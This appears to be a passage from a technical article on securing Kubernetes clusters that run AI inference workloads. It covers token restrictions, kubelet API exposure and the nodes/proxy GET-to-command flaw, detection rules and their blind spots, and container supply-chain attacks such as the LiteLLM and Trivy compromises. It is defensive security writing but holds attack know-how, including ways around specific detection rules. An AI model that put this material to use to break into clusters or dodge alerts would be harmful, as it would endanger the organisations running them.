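A newer restriction lets a kubelet request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already use or that an administrator has granted through RBAC. Kubernetes left it off by default in version 1.32 after problems with some volume types, but has turned it on by default since 1.33. The project supports only its last three releases, Bisi notes, so every currently supported version has the restriction on unless someone has disabled it. Clusters on a provider's extended support may still run an older version.

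The restriction stops an intruder on an inference node from getting, for example, a token for a payment service that no pod there uses. But almost every node has a pod with a default token, whose audience is the API server, so the restriction nearly always allows tokens for the API server. It also doesn't limit which account the token belongs to.

This matters most for node agents such as storage drivers and log collectors, which run a pod on every node. An intruder with any node's identity can request such an agent's token without breaking any of the rules. The intruder at Hugging Face did this with a storage driver's account, and according to trackr.live, the audience restriction would very likely not have prevented it.

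The remedy is to reduce the agents' permissions. An agent that mounts disks on one node should not be able to create pods across the cluster. Many storage drivers have a separate controller that needs broader permissions, and a team can keep that controller on nodes that run no inference pods. An attacker who steals a GPU node's identity then can't use it to request the controller's token.

### A cloud identity for each pod

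Blocking the metadata service leaves the model server without a way to fetch its weights if it relied on the node's role. The major cloud providers solve this with identities for individual pods. In a common version of the design:

1. The pod receives a second token whose audience is the cloud provider.
2. The pod sends it to the provider, which checks the signature against the keys that the cluster publishes.
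3. The provider checks that the token's subject, the service account, may use the requested cloud role.
4. The provider returns temporary credentials for that role only.

A model server's role can then let it read one storage folder and nothing else. The second token has its own volume, so turning off the default mount normally doesn't affect it.

An intruder in the pod can still use the pod's own cloud identity. In the 86-second breach that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, a per-pod identity would have limited what the stolen credentials could access, though it would not have made the request for them look more suspicious. A cloud provider that checks only a token's signature and expiry may accept it after the pod is gone, so a short lifetime is especially useful here.

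Image downloads have a similar weakness, because registry credentials that belong to the node are available to any pod on it (Kubernetes, 2025). A feature in beta since version 1.34 lets the kubelet use a token from the pod's own service account instead. On a shared GPU node, this would keep one team's private images away from another team's pods.

### Alerting on 9,000 token requests a day

Suppose a cluster runs 300 pods with one-hour tokens. The kubelet renews each token at 80% of its lifetime, which is every 48 minutes, or 30 times a day. The audit log then records 9,000 TokenRequest calls a day. If an intruder makes three more and every call triggers an alert, only about one alert in 3,000 would come from the intruder.

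Turning off mounting also reduces the noise. If 250 of the 300 pods are model servers that never call the API server, only 50 still need tokens, and the volume drops to 1,500 a day. That is still far too many to investigate, so the alert should depend on something unusual in the request:

- A node requests a token for an account that has no pod on that node. Kubernetes should refuse, so a success means that the node restriction isn't working, and a refusal may mean that someone is testing it.
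- The request names an audience that no workload in the cluster uses.
- The requested lifetime is unusual, such as 24 hours in a cluster where every volume asks for one.
- The caller is a person or an ordinary workload. Elastic's rule covers this case. It excludes nodes and every account in the `kube-system` namespace, so it can't detect a stolen node identity.

The request body contains the token's audience and lifetime, so the audit policy needs to record these calls at the Request level. RequestResponse would be a mistake because it would also log the response, which contains the new token.

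The first check needs an up-to-date list of which pods run on which node, because a kubelet requests a token seconds after a pod arrives. If the list refreshes every five minutes and 60 pods start in a day, most of those starts could cause a false alert. Waiting ten minutes before comparing a token request with the list removes nearly all of these false alerts, but it also delays real ones. According to trackr.live, such a list can also stop updating without anyone noticing, so its age deserves its own alert.

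These checks don't detect an intruder who requests a node agent's token with the usual audience and lifetime. The source address may help if the request came from somewhere other than the node. Timing may also help, because a kubelet rarely needs a second token for the same pod a few minutes after the first. The main exception is a kubelet that has just restarted.

### Signs that someone is using a stolen token

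The audit log can link each use of a token to the record of its issue. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* set out to make this easier by adding the token's ID and the pod's node to the available details. Records of requests made with a pod's token also include the pod's name, even if the request came from another machine, so comparing the pod's address with the request's source address is one of the best tests for theft. The test needs exceptions for pods on the host network and requests that pass through a proxy.

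A stale token is another good clue, because a thief with a copied token doesn't get the kubelet's renewals. A program that rereads its token file never presents a token more than about an hour old, so once a team has updated its old client libraries, any use of a stale token is worth investigating.

Elastic's rule *Service Account Token or Certificate Access Followed by Kubernetes API Request* raises an alert when an interactive process in a container opens the token file and the audit log shows a request with that pod's token within 60 seconds. An engineer debugging the pod can trigger it. It can also miss automated theft, since malware need not run interactively. Unit 42 describes two automated tools, the TeamPCP worm and the VoidLink framework, that look for service-account tokens as soon as they run. A rule that alerts when any unexpected process reads the file also covers non-interactive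 processes.

An intruder who explores with a stolen token will have many requests refused if the token's role is narrow. A model server's account normally gets no refusals, so even five in an hour would stand out. If the role is too broad, the same exploration succeeds and causes no refusals. Counting refusals over a day as well as an hour helps detect slower intruders. VoidLink, for example, adjusts its activity to how risky its surroundings appear.

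Some successful requests also deserve an alert:

- A workload's account lists the Secrets in a namespace. Controllers that manage Secrets do this constantly, but a model server shouldn't.
- A workload or node identity asks what it is allowed to do. trackr.live regards this as especially suspicious when a node's identity asks about `kube-system`, because kubelets have no reason to.
- Someone creates or changes a cluster-wide role binding outside a planned deployment.

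GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, reports when someone uses a node's cloud credentials from outside AWS or from another customer's account. According to trackr.live, if the activity continues from the same place, GuardDuty may learn to treat it as normal and stop reporting it. A team should therefore investigate any such finding fully, even if no others follow.

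## Closing the kubelet API

The kubelet on each node accepts requests directly, so an intruder with a stolen token can bypass the API server. If the token carries the wrong permission, the intruder can run commands in every container on that node.

### What the kubelet offers, and to whom

| Function | Who normally needs it | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks | Monitoring agents | Very little |
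| Metrics and resource statistics | Monitoring agents | The names of workloads and how busy they are |
| List of the node's pods | Monitoring and logging agents | Every pod's description, including any password written directly into its environment variables |
| Container logs | The API server, when an engineer asks for them | Credentials that a program has printed by mistake |
| The kubelet's configuration | Administrators | The kubelet's authentication settings |
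| Running commands in a container | The API server, when an engineer opens a shell | Control of the container, with its token, keys and model weights |

Requests reach the kubelet either through the API server or directly. When an engineer opens a shell in a pod, the API server checks the engineer's permissions, writes an audit record and passes the request to the kubelet. An identity with the `nodes/proxy` permission can also have the API server relay almost any other kubelet request. To reach the kubelet directly, a program connects to port 10250 on the node, as many monitoring agents do. The Kubernetes project warns that neither admission control nor audit logging covers direct requests. Aqua Security, a container security company, raised the same concern in earlier research on `nodes/proxy`.

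Kubelet permissions apply to nodes, so an administrator can't restrict them to one namespace. Monitoring agents also tend to run one copy per node under a shared service account, so each copy's permissions work on every kubelet in the cluster. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), the current redesign of these permissions, explicitly left out limiting an agent to its own node.

### Two settings that have to be right

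The kubelet first authenticates the caller using a client certificate, which the API server presents, or a token, which the kubelet has the API server verify. If a request carries neither and anonymous access is on, the kubelet treats the caller as an anonymous user. It then permits everything in AlwaysAllow mode, or checks the caller's permissions with the API server in Webhook mode.

| Anonymous access | Authorization mode | A caller with no credentials | A caller with an ordinary pod's token |
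|---|---|---|---|
| On | AlwaysAllow | Can run commands in any pod on the node | The same |
| Off | AlwaysAllow | Refused | Can run commands in any pod on the node, if the kubelet accepts tokens |
| On | Webhook | Refused, unless someone has given the anonymous user a role | Gets only what RBAC allows |
| Off | Webhook | Refused | Gets only what RBAC allows |

The combination in the first row is notorious, and Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* lists both settings as defaults. According to Kubernetes, most providers change them so that the kubelet checks callers with the control plane. The risk remains in hand-built clusters and on nodes where an engineer has turned anonymous access back on. Aqua Security describes teams doing this to debug a node directly.

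The problem in the second row is easier to miss because a scan from outside shows the kubelet correctly rejecting anonymous requests. An intruder in a model server has a valid token by default, so turning off anonymous access doesn't stop them.

An engineer can check both settings from an ordinary test pod by asking a kubelet for its list of pods. The request should return 401 (not authenticated) without credentials and 403 (not permitted) with the pod's own token, or time out in either case. A time-out only shows that the network blocked the request, so the engineer should also read the running kubelet's configuration on each type of node. GPU nodes often come from a different machine image and may have different settings.

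Switching a kubelet from AlwaysAllow to Webhook can break monitoring. Agents that previously needed no permission to read metrics now need it, and without it the metrics stop, along with any alerts based on them. KBY Technologies' *Switching the Kubelet to Webhook Authorization Cuts Off Monitoring Scrapers* recommends granting the agent this permission before changing the kubelet.

#### The read-only port

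Older kubelets also answered on port 10255, which has no authentication or authorization. Clients can't run commands through it, but they can read the pod list, including any passwords in it. The US defence department's configuration rules require administrators to disable the port and rate leaving it enabled as high severity (STIG Viewer, *The Kubernetes Kubelet must have the "readOnlyPort" flag disabled*, 2024). Kubernetes now disables the port by default.

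According to Kubernetes, many monitoring and logging agents moved to port 10250 after administrators closed the insecure port. Reading the pod list on port 10250 required the same `nodes/proxy` permission as running commands, so administrators often gave their agents the ability to run commands as well.

### Kubelets on the internet

In 2022, Trend Micro found 243,469 Kubernetes clusters with port 10250 exposed, using data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The figure sounds alarming, but most of those kubelets gave nothing away. The researchers sent each address an anonymous request:

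| Reply | Meaning | Number in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The connection failed or timed out | Almost 76,000 |
| 401 | The kubelet does not accept anonymous callers | Most of the rest |
| 403 | The kubelet accepts anonymous callers but refused this request | Almost 3,500 |
| 200 | The kubelet returned its list of pods | A smaller number, which Trend Micro did not give |

Only the last group clearly gave strangers access. Trend Micro did not try to run commands on those nodes but thought there was a high chance they would have worked. A 401 is not complete protection, because anyone who obtains a valid credential can try again from anywhere.

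An open port may not belong to a kubelet. Kudelski Security's *Pilfering Kubernetes Clusters* (2018) found 2.5 million hosts with port 10250 open, but only about 31,000 were kubelets. Unit 42 counted 1,030 exposed kubelets between October 2020 and February 2021. The two kubelet counts are so far apart that the difference probably reflects search methods more than any real trend.

There appears to be no public count of exposed kubelets from 2025 or 2026. A related series by the blogger raesene (2024) counted clusters that revealed their version number. It ended in February 2024, at 1,626,249 hosts, after the scanning company Censys withdrew free access to its data. Shadowserver's *HIGH*, a continuing report that warns network owners about accessible API servers, covers ports 6443 and 443, so a team that gets no warning from it could still have an exposed kubelet. To check, teams have to scan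 their own public addresses for ports 10250 and 10255.

Internet exposure also matters less here because the intruder is already in a pod, and pods can usually reach the kubelet port even when it is closed to the internet.

### How a read permission came to run commands

In January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton showed that many monitoring tools hold a permission, "get" on `nodes/proxy`, that lets them run commands in other pods. Administrators generally expect "get" to allow only reading, and expect running a command to require "create".

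The kubelet checks for the "create" permission when it receives an HTTP POST request and for "get" when it receives a GET request. Interactive commands need a connection that stays open in both directions, and WebSocket, one protocol for this, always starts with a GET request. A caller with "get" can therefore open a session, and the kubelet doesn't check permissions again for what the caller does next. When Helton sent the same command as a POST request, the kubelet refused it.

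A second design choice makes this possible. The kubelet has separate permissions for metrics and a few other functions, but `nodes/proxy` covers everything else, including running commands.

An intruder therefore needs a token with this permission and a network path to port 10250. They can then run commands in any pod on the nodes they can reach. Some will be privileged system pods, which give access to the node itself, so one monitoring agent's token can be enough to take over the cluster.

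Helton tested versions 1.34 and 1.35 and listed 69 Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes software) that mention the permission. They include charts for Prometheus, Datadog, Grafana's agent and OpenTelemetry, and for security tools such as Wiz's runtime sensor and Elastic's agent. The list also includes Node Feature Discovery, which labels nodes by their hardware and is common on GPU clusters. Not every installation is exposed, because some charts request the permission only when someone turns on an optional feature. Vendors may also have changed their charts since January, so a team has to check the roles in its own cluster.

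### Whether this is a bug

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes project on November 1, 2025. On January 23, 2026 the project's security team replied that the behaviour was intended and would get neither a fix nor a CVE number. Helton published three days later.

The maintainers agree that `nodes/proxy` is risky but object to the proposed fix, in which both the kubelet and the API server would recognise requests to run commands and check them for two permissions. They call this fix "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". They would rather give monitoring agents narrower permissions, so that the agents no longer need `nodes/proxy`, and consider retiring its use for monitoring later.

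Helton's best counterargument is that Kubernetes had just fixed the same mistake in the API server. When the Kubernetes command-line tool switched to WebSocket, the API server also began letting users with only "get" permission run commands in pods, and version 1.35 added a second check for "create". It is hard to see why a similar check would be architecturally wrong in the kubelet.

Helton's argument that authorization depends on the path is weaker. The API server refused a command that the kubelet accepted, but he sent a POST request to the API server and a WebSocket request to the kubelet, so the difference may come from the type of request. The maintainers' reply implies that the API server's proxy would need the same fix.

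The maintainers are right that a second check would not make `nodes/proxy` safe for a monitoring agent, which could still read the logs of every container on the node. But it would have removed the worst consequence in clusters that nobody reconfigures, and there are probably many of those. For now, defenders should treat "get" on `nodes/proxy` as permission to run commands. Kubernetes strengthened its documentation on this point on January 28, two days after Helton's article was published.

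### Fine-grained authorization

The narrower permissions became final in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026. Kubernetes lists these checks:

| Request to the kubelet | Permission checked first | Does `nodes/proxy` also work? |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | `nodes/metrics` | No |
| Resource statistics | `nodes/stats` | No |
| The node's own log files | `nodes/log` | No |
| The node's specification | `nodes/spec` | No |
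| Container checkpoints | `nodes/checkpoint` | No |
| Lists of pods | `nodes/pods` | Yes |
| Health | `nodes/healthz` | Yes |
| The kubelet's configuration | `nodes/configz` | Yes |
| Everything else, including running commands | `nodes/proxy` | It is the only check |

For pod lists, health and configuration, the kubelet first checks for the specific permission. If the caller lacks it, the kubelet checks for `nodes/proxy`, so that old agents keep working after an upgrade. An agent with the old role can therefore still do everything it could before, including running commands, until someone edits the role.

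Helton writes that administrators must turn this feature on, but according to Kubernetes it has been on by default since version 1.33. Both versions he tested would normally have had it on, and his method still worked. Kubernetes is due to release version 1.38 on December 16, 2026, and all currently supported versions have the feature on unless someone has disabled it. From version 1.36, it can no longer be disabled.

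The `nodes/log` permission covers only the node's own log files, so an agent that reads container logs through the kubelet still needs `nodes/proxy`. It would be safer for the agent to read the logs from the node's disk, through a read-only mount of the log directory alone, or to request them from the API server, which can authorize and record each request.

### Moving a GPU-metrics agent to a narrower role

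Suppose a cluster has 40 GPU nodes with 12 pods each, and a monitoring agent runs on every node under one service account. The agent reads metrics from the kubelet and uses the pod list to show which model is using each GPU.

| | Old role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "get" on `nodes/proxy` | "get" on `nodes/metrics`, `nodes/stats` and `nodes/pods` |
| What a thief with the token can read | Metrics, pod descriptions, container logs and kubelet settings | Metrics and pod descriptions |
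| Pods in which the thief can run commands | All 480, if the network allows it | None |

The change can go ahead without restarting a model server:

1. Check the kubelet version on every GPU node. Kubelets older than 1.33 normally don't recognise `nodes/pods`, so the agent would lose the pod list there.
2. Find out how the agent connects. The narrower permissions work only on direct connections to the kubelet. If the agent reads metrics through the API server's proxy, it needs a new address and a network rule that lets it reach port 10250.
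3. Create a second service account with the new role and run one copy of the agent under it. Check that the dashboards for that node still show both GPU load and pod names.
4. Move the other copies, then remove the old role binding.
5. Ask the API server whether either account may still "get" `nodes/proxy`. Both answers should be no. A yes usually means that another binding grants it, perhaps through a wildcard such as `nodes/*`.

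The kubelet caches authorization decisions, so the old permission may keep working briefly after step 4. An engineer who tests too early could wrongly conclude that the change failed.

If the agent doesn't need pod names, the team should leave out `nodes/pods` as well. Pod descriptions can contain passwords in plain text, and moving them into Secrets would protect them from every other agent that reads the pod list.

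Some agents could have stopped using `nodes/proxy` years ago. Kubernetes describes it as the permission that a metrics agent used to need, but *KEP-2862* lists `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` among the permissions that existed before the redesign. An agent that needs only these two and connects directly to the kubelet can switch to them without a newer kubelet.

The next upgrade of the agent's Helm chart may restore the old role. An admission policy can prevent this by rejecting any role that grants `nodes/proxy`. In *Kubernetes nodes/proxy GET → RCE*, Patel provides one for the policy engine Kyverno and suggests running it in report-only mode for one to two weeks before enforcing it. Patel's company offers commercial support for Kyverno. The sample policy checks for "get" and wildcards but accepts a role that grants only "create", which also allows running commands, so a team that copies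 the policy should add that verb. The team also needs to inventory existing roles, because the policy doesn't remove them.

### Signals for each path

| Path | Signal | Where to look | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the API server | A request for the `proxy` subresource of a node | Audit log | Anything typed after a session opens |
| Direct | A pod connects to port 10250 or 10255 | Flow records or runtime sensor | What the pod requested |
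| Direct | The kubelet asks whether an account may use `nodes/proxy` | Audit log | The function requested and the pod affected |
| Direct | A command starts in a container with no matching audit record | Runtime sensor and audit log together | Who sent the command |

#### Requests through the API server

Requests proxied to the kubelet through the API server are the easiest to investigate, because the audit record includes the path of the kubelet endpoint the caller requested. Elastic's prebuilt rule *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* detects them. It ignores requests for health checks and metrics, which would otherwise flood it with alerts, and all requests from accounts in the `kube-system` namespace.

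Two of the rule's exclusions could hide an attack. The rule ignores any address that contains the word "metrics", even as part of a pod's name, so a command sent to a pod called "gpu-metrics" would not trigger an alert. Matching the exact function instead of the word fixes this. The rule also ignores requests for the kubelet's configuration, although Elastic's investigation notes list these as a sign of an intruder.

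#### Direct connections

Elastic's *Kubelet API Connection Attempt to Internal IP* rule flags connections to the kubelet ports from download tools, scripting languages and programs in temporary directories. Many model servers are Python programs, so the rule would cover an intruder who works from inside the server's process. It would miss a compiled program with an unremarkable name in an ordinary directory.

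The rule can be simpler for inference pods because a model server has no reason to contact a kubelet. Any connection from such a pod to port 10250 deserves an alert, whichever program made it. Health checks don't trigger this alert because the kubelet opens those connections to the pod.

#### The kubelet's own queries

In Webhook mode, the kubelet must query the API server to authorize a request, and the audit log can record that query. *Detecting direct access to the Kubelet* shows sample records from January 2022 in which the query contains the calling account, the node and `nodes/proxy`. These authorization queries need the RequestResponse audit level, but the separate queries that verify tokens should stay at Metadata because they contain the tokens.

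The records are easy to misread. The user field names the node because the kubelet sends the request, and the caller's name is in the request body. The "allow" annotation means only that the kubelet was allowed to send the request. In the sample, the request body also contains the placeholder "allowed: false", but the API server's actual decision, in the response, is true.

The cache creates a larger problem because the query doesn't specify which function the caller wants, so the same cached answer can cover both listing pods and running a command. If a monitoring agent has just used `nodes/proxy` to list pods, an intruder with its token could run a command on that node without triggering a new query. Alerts on these queries are therefore least reliable for accounts like the agent's, which attackers most want.

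Moving agents to narrower permissions fixes much of this. Once the GPU-metrics agent has `nodes/pods`, the kubelet no longer checks whether the agent has `nodes/proxy`. Nearly all the remaining `nodes/proxy` checks should be for the API server's own identity, so a check for any other account is worth investigating immediately.

A kubelet in AlwaysAllow mode doesn't ask for authorization at all. The least secure setting therefore also removes this signal.

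#### What nobody records

When someone sends a request directly to the kubelet, the Kubernetes audit log never contains the command, the target pod or the output. A runtime sensor on that pod's node can record the command as it starts. If the audit log has no matching request to run the command, someone may have sent it directly to the kubelet or used the container runtime's socket. Health checks that run a command also have no matching request, so a detection rule based on this mismatch needs a list of them to exclude.

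Reading container logs directly is even harder to detect, because it starts no process in the container. At best, a defender sees a connection to the kubelet and an authorization query, so they have to assume the intruder read every log on that node.

### Blocking the port and where that fails

Kubernetes network policies control traffic between pods, or between pods and the network outside the cluster. A policy that denies outgoing traffic by default and allows only what a model server needs can stop the server from reaching kubelets on other nodes. Patel recommends this as a second layer of protection in case a role is still too broad. Helton agreed that blocking the port would stop the attack, but had not tested what else it might break.

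Network policies have several limits here:

- They often don't apply to pods on the host network, whose traffic comes from the node's own address. Many monitoring agents run this way, and they are also the pods most likely to hold `nodes/proxy`.
- Standard policies exempt traffic between a pod and the node it runs on. Some network plugins can block it, but others leave the local kubelet reachable.
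- They have no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces them.
- They don't stop a pod that may contact the API server from using its proxy. That path at least leaves an audit record.

A firewall on the nodes can cover part of the first gap. If every agent needs only the kubelet on its own node, the firewall can reject connections to port 10250 from other nodes. An intruder who takes over one host-network agent would then have direct access to only one node's pods, or 12 of the 480 in the example. The firewall must still allow connections from the control plane, or engineers will lose access to logs and shells. It must also allow them from any central metrics service, and if that service runs on a GPU node's host network, the firewall can't distinguish it from an intruder on the same host network.

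An engineer can test the rules by trying to connect to port 10250 from an ordinary pod, first on the pod's own node and then on another, and repeating both attempts from a pod on the host network. If the ordinary pod can connect on its own node, only the kubelet's authorization settings and the cluster's roles protect that node.

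## Verifying images and dependencies

An attacker who gets code into a pod's image doesn't need to break into the pod. The code runs with the pod's token, keys and network access as soon as the container starts, in every copy of the pod.

### What an inference image contains

A container image is a stack of read-only layers, each a compressed archive of files, plus a manifest that lists them. According to *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Vellore Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each layer's name is a hash of its contents, so a node can check that it received exactly what the publisher uploaded. The image digest is a hash of the manifest, so it identifies the exact contents of every layer.

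| Part | Typical contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Debian or Ubuntu, with a shell and system libraries | The Linux distribution |
| GPU libraries | CUDA | NVIDIA |
| Python packages | PyTorch and everything it depends on | Many separate projects |
| Serving software | A model server such as vLLM | An open-source project or the team itself |
| Weights, in some images | The model's parameters | The model's publisher |

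AWS's vLLM image has 38 layers and is 9.7 GiB compressed, which is too large to review by hand. *ML in a Box* (2026) studied open-source machine-learning projects and found that base images, the ready-made images that projects build on, account for only about 16% of the size of inference images. A team that approves only its base image therefore leaves most of the contents unchecked.

Attackers can alter an image at five points:

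- The base image, which passes its contents on to everything built from it.
- A package that the build downloads.
- The build system, where hostile code can change the result or steal publishing credentials.
- The registry that stores images. Someone with a publisher's password can upload an image under a trusted name.
- A tag, the readable label on an image, such as "v2.4". Anyone who can push to the repository can usually move a tag to different contents.

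A malicious image can also attack the node before its own program starts, through flaws like NVIDIAScape.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that routes requests to different model providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index that Python's installer downloads packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

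According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the package's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so the code also ran in programs that never used LiteLLM.

If the malware found a usable service-account token, it tried to spread through the cluster. The container security company ARMO reports that the malware read Secrets in every namespace the token could reach and created a privileged pod in the `kube-system` namespace on each node. Many clusters exempt that namespace from Pod Security checks, so enforcing Baseline elsewhere would not have stopped these pods, but giving the token a narrow role would have. The pods used an ordinary public image, so a rule covering `kube-system` that accepted only the organization's own signed images would have rejected them.

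PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions and puts the time between upload and quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's time fits the download count better, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since one build server may download a package many times a day. A team checking its logs should use the longest window, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, from LiteLLM's advice to users.

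In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the theft to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that attackers had compromised five days earlier. LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy without pinning its version, in an environment that also held long-lived publishing credentials. With those credentials, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

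LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pins the version of each dependency. Companies that built their own images that day without pinning versions may have included the malware. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer without a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed.

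### A backdoor in base images

In March 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that several Linux distributions had already shipped. More than a year later, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the largest public registry, still contained it. Other publishers had built on those images, bringing the total to more than 35, including an image for running software builds and several with the computer-vision library OpenCV.

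The true number is probably higher, because Binarly searched only a small part of Docker Hub, looked only at Debian and did not check beyond images built directly on the 12. Debian declined to remove its images and called them "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*.

The danger to a model server is small because an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and a network path to an SSH server in the container, which model servers rarely run. The case matters more as a warning about old images, since a team that pinned one of the affected images in March 2024 and never rebuilt would still have the backdoor.

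### Overwritten tags

The attackers who compromised Trivy also used Aqua Security's credentials to publish malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), they pointed the "latest" tag at malicious images three times between March 19 and 22, including once after Aqua Security's initial cleanup.

On April 22, someone used stolen credentials to do the same to KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for configuration files. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) says the attacker overwrote five existing tags and added two new ones. The altered scanner still worked but also sent its results, which often contain passwords from the scanned files, to the attacker. Docker's telemetry showed that only a small number of users had downloaded the malicious images.

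### Seven steps and what each one proves

1. Pin every image by digest, in deployments and in build recipes. A digest proves that each node runs the same bytes. Docker cautions that it doesn't prove who built them or from what source.
2. Copy approved base images into a private registry and build only from those copies. This prevents outsiders from changing or deleting what the builds use. The vLLM build file lets users substitute a mirrored base in this way. A cache that automatically copies from a public registry doesn't provide the same protection, because it can fetch a moved tag too.
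3. Lock packages with hashes. The installer then refuses any file that differs from the one the team chose, but the hash doesn't prove that the original was harmless. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a lock file.
4. Record the contents in a software bill of materials, a list of every package and version in the finished image. It doesn't make the image safer, but it can quickly show which running pods contain, say, LiteLLM 1.82.8. It misses packages that a pod installs after it starts, another reason to forbid such installations.
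5. Sign the finished image and attach build provenance, a signed record of which system built the image and from which source. The signature proves that someone with access to the signing key or identity approved these exact bytes.
6. Verify the signature and provenance at admission, using a tool such as Kyverno. The rule should name the expected signer, source and build system, since attackers can produce valid signatures of their own.
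7. Rebuild on a schedule, such as monthly, and immediately after a serious flaw. A rebuild picks up security fixes that pinning would otherwise keep out. Comparing the new bill of materials with the last one shows what changed.

A waiting period makes the third step safer. PyPI suggests refusing packages less than three days old, which would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. A three-day wait wouldn't have helped with xz, because the affected Debian images date from March 11, more than two weeks before the backdoor was discovered. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

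Checking image signatures at admission can stop a service from scaling. If the verifier can't reach the registry, it must either refuse new pods or admit them unchecked. Refusing is safer for production. Keeping the signatures in the same private registry as the images removes one possible point of failure.

An engineer can test the policy in every namespace by submitting an unsigned image and then one signed with the wrong key. The API server should refuse both. A separate test build with one wrong package hash should fail before producing an image.

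### When the build system signs malware

On May 11, 2026, attackers compromised 42 packages of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. Every malicious release carried valid provenance, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) from SLSA, an open framework that grades how well a build system protects its output. The attackers had planted code in a cache that several build jobs shared. When the real release job used the cache, their code ran inside that job and took its credential for signing and publishing. The provenance accurately named TanStack's repository and release process, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

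Provenance did help in the KICS attack. The attackers had a publishing password but no access to Checkmarx's build system, so they built the images from their own repository. Docker noticed the unfamiliar source, found no matching release from Checkmarx and quarantined the images. Its review began within about half an hour of the upload.

The SLSA project says a build system that met its standard's third level would have prevented the TanStack attack. That level requires builds to be unable to affect each other's caches or reach the platform's signing key. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument seems sound because the attack relied on a shared cache and an exposed credential. Even a perfectly isolated build would still sign malicious source code. An independent party can rebuild the same source elsewhere and compare the results, which would reveal tampering in the original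 build system but not in the source.

Vulnerability scanners don't fill this gap because they mainly compare an image's packages with a list of known flaws. Docker notes that a scanner would have had no reason to flag the malicious Trivy image. A scanner also has access to the build, so a compromised scanner can put the build at risk, as happened with LiteLLM. Scanners should run at a pinned version, in a separate job without publishing credentials.

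Images can also leak credentials. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) describes GitHub tokens with no expiry date in two public development images from Apache projects. An attacker could have used the tokens to change source code or build instructions wherever the accounts had write access. A token deleted in a later layer remains readable in the earlier one, so a team should search every layer before publishing an image.

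### Weights outside the image

Most model servers download their weights after the pod starts, so admission checks cover the images but not the weights. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this gap in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. If an attacker replaces the weights in cloud storage, the pod still passes every image check and KServe serves the replacement. If the file format can contain code, loading the file may also run it.

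One remedy is to package the weights as their own image and mount it through an image volume, a Kubernetes feature that became stable in version 1.36. The weights then have a digest, and the node can keep them for the next pod. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB of weights, a new pod was ready in 11.7 seconds when it used a stored copy and 40.7 minutes when it had to download the weights from object storage, but the first download of the image took up to twice as long as an ordinary download. Verification tools need custom settings to find image volumes, so a team that turns these tools on should check that its policy covers image volumes.

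For weights that stay in ordinary storage, Kliukovkin proposes that KServe check the download's hash against an expected digest. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. KServe had not adopted the proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026, but a team can add a similar check to its own download step.

Keeping weights in a separate image also makes monthly rebuilds practical, because a security fix to the serving software doesn't require uploading the weights again.

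### A tag moves overnight and 40 pods start

Suppose a chat service runs 20 pods from an image tagged "v2.4". At 2 a.m., someone who has a stolen registry password but can't sign images moves the tag to a malicious image. At 7 a.m., demand rises and the autoscaler adds 40 pods. Ten go to nodes that already hold the old image, and 30 go to nodes that have never run it.

| How the deployment names the image | New pods with the old image | New pods with the malicious image | Refused |
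|---|---|---|---|
| Tag "v2.4" | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Tag "latest" | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tag "v2.4", with a signature check | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Digest, with or without a signature check | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Kubernetes' *Images* explains the difference between the first two rows. By default, a node reuses a stored image with an ordinary tag, but checks the registry each time it starts a container from an image tagged "latest". With "latest", even one of the original 20 pods would switch to the malicious image if its container crashed and restarted.

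In the third row, the admission policy looks up the tag at 7 a.m. and finds the malicious image, which has no valid signature. It rejects even the ten pods whose nodes hold a good copy. The service stays at a third of the capacity it needs, but no credentials leave the cluster.

If a deployment pins the image by digest, moving the tag has no effect. The service could still fail to scale if the attacker deleted the old image from the registry, but keeping a private copy protects against that.

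A signature check does not stop an attacker who controls the build system and can sign a malicious image. It also does not stop an attacker from moving a tag to an older, properly signed version with a known flaw. A deployment that specifies its image by digest is safe from both attacks until someone deploys a new version.

Some admission tools replace tags with digests automatically. A tool that does this when the team creates the Deployment pins the good image, but one that does it only as each pod starts would look up the tag at 7 a.m. and pin the malicious image.

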